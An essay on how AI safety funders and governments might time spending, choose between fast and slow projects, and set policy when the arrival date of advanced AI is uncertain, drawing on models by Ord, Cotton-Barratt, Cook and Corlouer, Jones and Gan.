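In 2014 Toby Ord considered when a year of work on a distant danger does the most good. His main reason for delay was that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what would help. Someone could spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, only for developers to build another kind or for other people to solve the problem anyway.

Ord also gave reasons to start early. A field's direction is easier to change before many people have committed to the wrong one. Training is useful for more years, and a researcher recruited now may recruit several others. Some research has to happen in sequence, so doubling the staff near the deadline won't halve the time. Ord concluded that people should spend the early years mostly on finding the right direction and building up skills, money and more researchers, and leave most research on specific dangers until later.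 He assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 years or more away. Many forecasters now expect a much shorter wait, which weakens his case for delay.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave another reason to do specific research early. If AI comes late, many people will have had time to work on its dangers, but if it comes early, only those already working on them will have. He compared AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with AI arriving in the 50 years after that ("later").

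His argument depends on diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he suggests assuming that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. One more year of work then does ten times as much good on top of 10 years' work as on top of 100. This gives

value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = P × A × T

where P is how likely "soon" is compared with "later", A is how well today's work is aimed at the "soon" problem compared with the "later" one, and T is how many times more work the "later" problem will eventually receive. Researchers at Cotton-Barratt's Oxford institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together, these come to 3.3, so an extra year of work was about three times as valuable if aimed at early arrival, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

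In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work attracts more work, so that a field made 1% larger today stays 1% larger. This model favours the "later" problem by about 1.5 to 1. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and thinks the truth lies between them. The estimates also varied widely, with those for T ranging from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4, even the first model favours "later" work. The numbers are too rough to settle which problem deserves more money, but they show that a funder shouldn't ignore early arrival just because it is less likely.

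Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would ignore the possibility of AI coming soon because they hate to look silly. If the chance is 1%, then 99 times out of 100 someone who prepared for it will appear to have wasted years of their life.

By "soon" he meant before 2035, which no longer looks unlikely, and the same argument is now made about shorter periods. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It questions whether the earliest date deserves extra weight, because by 2035 there would be more trained researchers and a better understanding of the problem, while funders could hardly spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027.

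The note also estimates that a future in which people keep control of AI is worth 30 to 50% more if automation comes in 2035 instead of 2027, partly because institutions would have more time to adapt. That figure is guesswork. The note argues more convincingly that an experienced researcher can start on an urgent problem at once, whereas a grant often has little effect until someone has hired and trained a team. Researchers may therefore do most good by preparing for early automation, and funders by preparing for somewhat later automation.

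### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to calculate what share of its capital a funder should spend each year. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Their imaginary funder pays for research and for influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The more research and influence it has built up, the better its chance of success when AI arrives. It chooses the spending plan that gives the highest

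overall chance of success = sum over all years of (chance that AI arrives that year × chance of success if it does)

with a small discount for other catastrophes. Money still in the bank when AI arrives is mostly wasted, which is a reason to spend sooner, while investment growth is a reason to save. Diminishing returns are a reason to spread spending out. In the model, doubling one year's research budget produces only 23% more research, so spending the same sum over two years instead of one gives about 62% more.

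The main result was that funders, who were then spending at most 3% of their capital a year, should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. For a safety problem of medium difficulty, the best spending rate this decade was about 30% a year if the median date for AI was 2030, 12% if it was 2040 and 10% if it was 2050. The best plan was usually 5 to 15% better than spending only each year's investment growth.

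Cook and Corlouer's recommended rates were all above 3%, which makes the direction of their advice more reliable than any single figure. But their model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The model also doesn't properly include research funded by others, and it assumes that funders can't affect when AI arrives.

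The funders' own wealth also turned out to be hard to predict. Cook and Corlouer counted about $32 billion available to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, and assumed that this sum would grow by 20% a year at first. More than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after they published. The risk of losing savings is another reason to spend them sooner.

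Cook and Corlouer also sorted the $243.5 million that Open Philanthropy had given by October 2022 to reduce risks from AI. They divided it very roughly into $132 million for research and $111 million for influence. Their best plans also split the money about equally between the two. But these totals don't show which AI arrival dates the grants were meant for. A grant to train students and a grant to test next month's model may both count as research, although training students is of little use if AI arrives next year.

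### A fast project and a slow one

Suppose a funder can support one of two safety projects that cost the same. The fast one takes a year, is worth 1 if it finishes before advanced AI arrives, and has a 90% chance of doing so. The slow one takes five years and is worth 3. The fast project has an expected value of 0.9, so the slow one is the better bet if

3 × chance of finishing in time > 0.9

which means a chance above 30%. The slow project can therefore be the right choice even if it will probably finish too late.

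A funder who is certain that AI will arrive within three years assumes the slow project has no chance of success and always picks the fast one. If the slow project's chance is really 60%, this funder gets 0.9 instead of 1.8. A funder who is certain that AI is decades away always picks the slow project. If that project's chance is really 20%, this funder gets 0.6 instead of 0.9.

Planning for a single date causes the same problem. Suppose two equally credible forecasters agree about the fast project, but one gives the slow project a 10% chance and the other gives it 80%. Their average is 45%, which makes the slow project worth 1.35. A funder who planned only for the first forecaster's date would reject it.

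Ord makes a similar calculation in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and he once thought there was no time to write another about the risks facing humanity. But he gave AI only about a one in five chance of transforming the world in that time, so a book would keep 80% of its value. He guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI's arrival.

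The answer should be different for people with shorter timelines. If the chance of AI arriving were the same every year, the slow project would be the better bet if that chance was below about 24%. Ord's estimate works out at roughly 4% a year, while the AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026 implies more than 24%. Readers who trust both about equally should average the slow project's chances under each, as with the two forecasters.

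The comparison also changes if people are scarcer than money. A team that could complete a fast project worth 1 every year would always do better that way than by spending five years on a project worth 3. Slow projects make sense for a team only when short ones can't add up to the same result. For instance, a series of one-year studies doesn't found a new research field or give anyone a doctorate.

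A large funder can support both projects that prepare for AI arriving early and projects that prepare for it arriving late, and usually should, because each extra grant of one kind tends to add less than the last. Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who already work on AI's dangers may do too little to prepare for late arrival. Anyone could check this if funders published how much of their spending would be useful if AI came within two years, within ten, or later.

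### Waiting for AI to do the research

If AI will soon do research cheaply, a funder might get far more for its money by waiting. How much more depends on which parts of research AI can do. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so the slow ones hold back the rest. With what he considers a typical strength of bottleneck, his model implies that

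largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of current spending on tasks AI can't speed up)²

About two-thirds of research spending goes on people and one-third on equipment, materials and buildings. If AI made the second group infinitely productive but did none of the people's work, research would go 1 ÷ (2/3)² = 2.25 times as fast. If it also did a quarter of the people's tasks, half the spending would still go on slow tasks and research would go 4 times as fast. If it did 90% of their tasks, research would go 225 times as fast.

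The factor of 225 requires infinitely productive microscopes and buildings as well as infinitely clever AI. If AI could speed up only half of the spending on equipment and the rest of that group, having it do 90% of people's tasks would make research about 18 times as fast. Jones bases his view of bottlenecks partly on the history of computers. His computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' progress in understanding the economy hasn't sped up nearly as much.

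Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, and smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments take much of the time. Safety research includes both kinds of work. AI could probably write code to test a model's honesty very quickly, but it can't make a parliament pass a law sooner or shorten the years an inspector needs to gain experience.

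*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that AI is rapidly taking over the technical execution of alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Africa thinks people are still needed to turn a vague worry into a precise question and to judge whether the question captures the worry. He expected this to remain true for at least 18 months from March 2026, and wants funders to stop paying for extra people to carry out experiments. His view fits the evidence that models are better at choosing the next experiment than at choosing between proposals.

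The need to check AI's work is a further limit. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary experimental science, so they could probably check experiments done by AI. Conceptual work is harder to check, because often the only way to evaluate it is to think about it. A funder who waits for AI to do conceptual research cheaply may end up with thousands of papers that nobody can trust, some of them written by the systems whose safety is in doubt.

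Even if AI research is good and cheap, waiting for it is a gamble on having time to use it. Suppose a funder can buy one unit of safety research now, or wait two years and buy five units from AI researchers for the same money. If there is time to use AI researchers before the danger arrives, everyone will use them and the field will produce 100 units in total. If there isn't, it will produce only 10. Following Cotton-Barratt, suppose that research is worth the percentage it adds to the total:

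| | There is time to use AI researchers | There is no time |
|---|---|---|
| Buy one unit now | adds 1% | adds 10% |
| Wait and buy five units | adds 5% | adds nothing |

If both cases are equally likely, buying now adds 5.5% on average and waiting adds 2.5%. Although waiting buys five times as much research, it is better only if the chance of having time is above about 71%.

A small trial can be a good compromise. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) studies companies deciding when to adopt AI, and finds that expecting faster progress can make adopting today's AI throughout the business less attractive, even though it makes AI more valuable overall. A pilot project lets a company learn things it can use with next year's system. But if a company learns mainly by using AI at full scale, waiting may cost more than it saves. A safety funder could likewise pay a few teams to work with AI systems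 that do research now, so that somebody knows how to direct and check these systems when they improve.

Some work loses its value if people put it off. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power after advanced AI arrives. Countries may agree to share the benefits of AI while each fears being left out, but a country that has already come out ahead will have less reason to agree. The paper also notes that some problems will arise before AI is good enough to help with them.

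### Policy without an agreed date

Like funders, governments must make decisions about AI without knowing how it will develop, but their mistakes affect everyone. The main policy proposals differ most in their downsides if AI advances faster or slower than expected.

In 2017, Yudkowsky argued for acting before experts agree, citing a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone know that it is acceptable to leave. He expects no such alarm for advanced AI, because people will be able to argue about every sign until the end, and he concludes that anyone who waits for agreement will wait too long.

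In Cook and Corlouer's model, an alarm that gave funders six months' warning raised their measure of success by 36% if they could spend 10% of their money in that time. If Yudkowsky is right, funders shouldn't count on that improvement.

If AI comes sooner than expected, acting early is the best policy. If it comes later, the harm from having acted early depends on the action. Yudkowsky was arguing for early safety research, which at worst wastes some salaries. His argument is weaker for halting AI development, which could delay medicines and other benefits for decades if the danger is distant. Ord also worries that if people announce a date and it passes without incident, the public will stop listening to them.

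Narayanan and Kapoor draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. They argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. They want governments to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by securing computer networks and strengthening public institutions. Much of this would be useful however AI develops, so little is lost if advanced AI comes late.

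Resilience works less well if advanced AI comes soon, because institutions take years to improve, and resilience can't help with a disaster that leaves nobody able to recover. Governments also can't avoid estimating probabilities. A government that spends $1 billion on network security and nothing on preventing a loss of control over AI has judged that network attacks are more likely or easier to prevent, even if it never wrote down a number.

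Better forecasts of policies' effects might eventually help, but they are hard to get. Alexander points out that forecasting what will happen if a government adopts a policy isn't the same as forecasting what the policy will cause. For instance, governments might restrict AI mainly when it already looks dangerous, so disasters could be more common after restrictions even if the restrictions reduce them. The Forecasting Research Institute is using a strategy game, which researchers can replay with a single change, to test whether AI forecasters can distinguish what follows an action from what the action causes.

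A third proposal is to agree now on measures that take effect only when AI shows a specified ability. For example, a law could require a company to protect a model against theft once tests show that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. People who disagree about when this will happen can still agree about what to do if it does. The rule costs little more than the testing until the ability appears, and takes effect then, however early that is, provided that the tests detect the ability and the safeguards are ready.

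Safeguards may well not be ready in time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a regulator who wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe at about 1% without delaying AI by more than a year, for fear that a rival country would catch up. The cap depends on measured risk instead of a date, but meeting it requires safety research to progress fast enough. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety research. Cutting the danger that much would take about 17 months, even if a laboratory used all its computing power for safety. The laboratory has 30 months, with 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. The regulator can therefore meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

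One of the policies Gan examines starts with safety research alone, then follows the original development plan after a delay. The delay gives up less than it seems to, because the laboratory's computing power quadruples every year. A laboratory that starts a year late can match the original pace of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. In the scenario, a policy of this kind leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, which other forecasters dispute, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't establish how large the danger is.

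The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts wrote for a group of governments in 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on weak evidence may impose rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while one that waits for strong evidence may be unprepared. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that waiting is like putting off home insurance until smoke is coming under the kitchen door, when it is too late to buy it. The comparison suits cheap preparations, but not a halt to AI development, which would be much more expensive.

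| Policy | If AI comes sooner than expected | If AI comes later than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Start safety research before experts agree | More of the work is finished in time | Some of it is out of date |
| Halt or sharply limit development now | Buys time, if other countries do the same | Delays benefits, perhaps for many years |
| Build resilience | Much of it is unfinished | Most of it is useful anyway |
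| Set rules that stated abilities trigger | Works if tests and safeguards are ready | Costs little beyond the testing |
| Wait for strong evidence | Leaves little time to respond | Avoids unnecessary rules |

If AI comes late, a government loses fairly little by having funded early research, built resilience or adopted triggered rules, and it can do all three. They also make up for one another's weaknesses, since triggered rules need safeguards that early research may provide, and resilience helps if a test misses a dangerous ability. A halt is the hardest policy to judge without knowing when AI will come, because both its benefits and its harms could be enormous.

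### What "nobody knows" can justify

Supporters of restrictions on AI can say that nobody knows whether the next model will be safe, and opponents can say the same about whether it will be dangerous. Both claims may be true, so neither can settle the argument.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a podcast interview, includes a list of common mistakes, one of which is using "we don't know" as a reason to carry on as usual. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but changes nothing because experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt. The opposite mistake would be to evacuate the town permanently because nobody can prove that the volcano is safe. The mayor needs to weigh the chance of an eruption and the harm it would do against the harm of leaving.

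A government can sometimes make a decision about AI without knowing the probability of disaster precisely. Suppose a restriction would certainly prevent an AI disaster that would cost 100, and credible estimates of the chance of disaster run from 1% to 50%. The restriction is worth between 1 and 50. Whichever estimate is right, the government should adopt it if it costs 0.5 and reject it if it costs 60. If it costs 10, the government should adopt it only if the chance is above 10%, and not knowing the chance isn't an argument for either choice.

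Ignorance alone is therefore a good reason to take cheap precautions and to avoid steps that would be hard to reverse. People who want an expensive restriction have to argue that the harm would be severe or permanent and that the restriction would prevent it, while people who want no restriction have to argue that the harm is unlikely or manageable, or that the restriction would do more damage. Both sides can make these arguments without agreeing on a date, but neither can just appeal to humility instead.

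Ignorance is also a reason to pay for better measurements. The case for slowing AI development depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who knows only that safety research is productive enough for the policy to work has to accept the 13% cost to customers. A regulator who knew that the research was as productive as the scenario assumes could choose a policy that cost customers 4.1%. If the regulator can't rule out that safety research achieves nothing, no policy can guarantee meeting the limits on both risk and delay.
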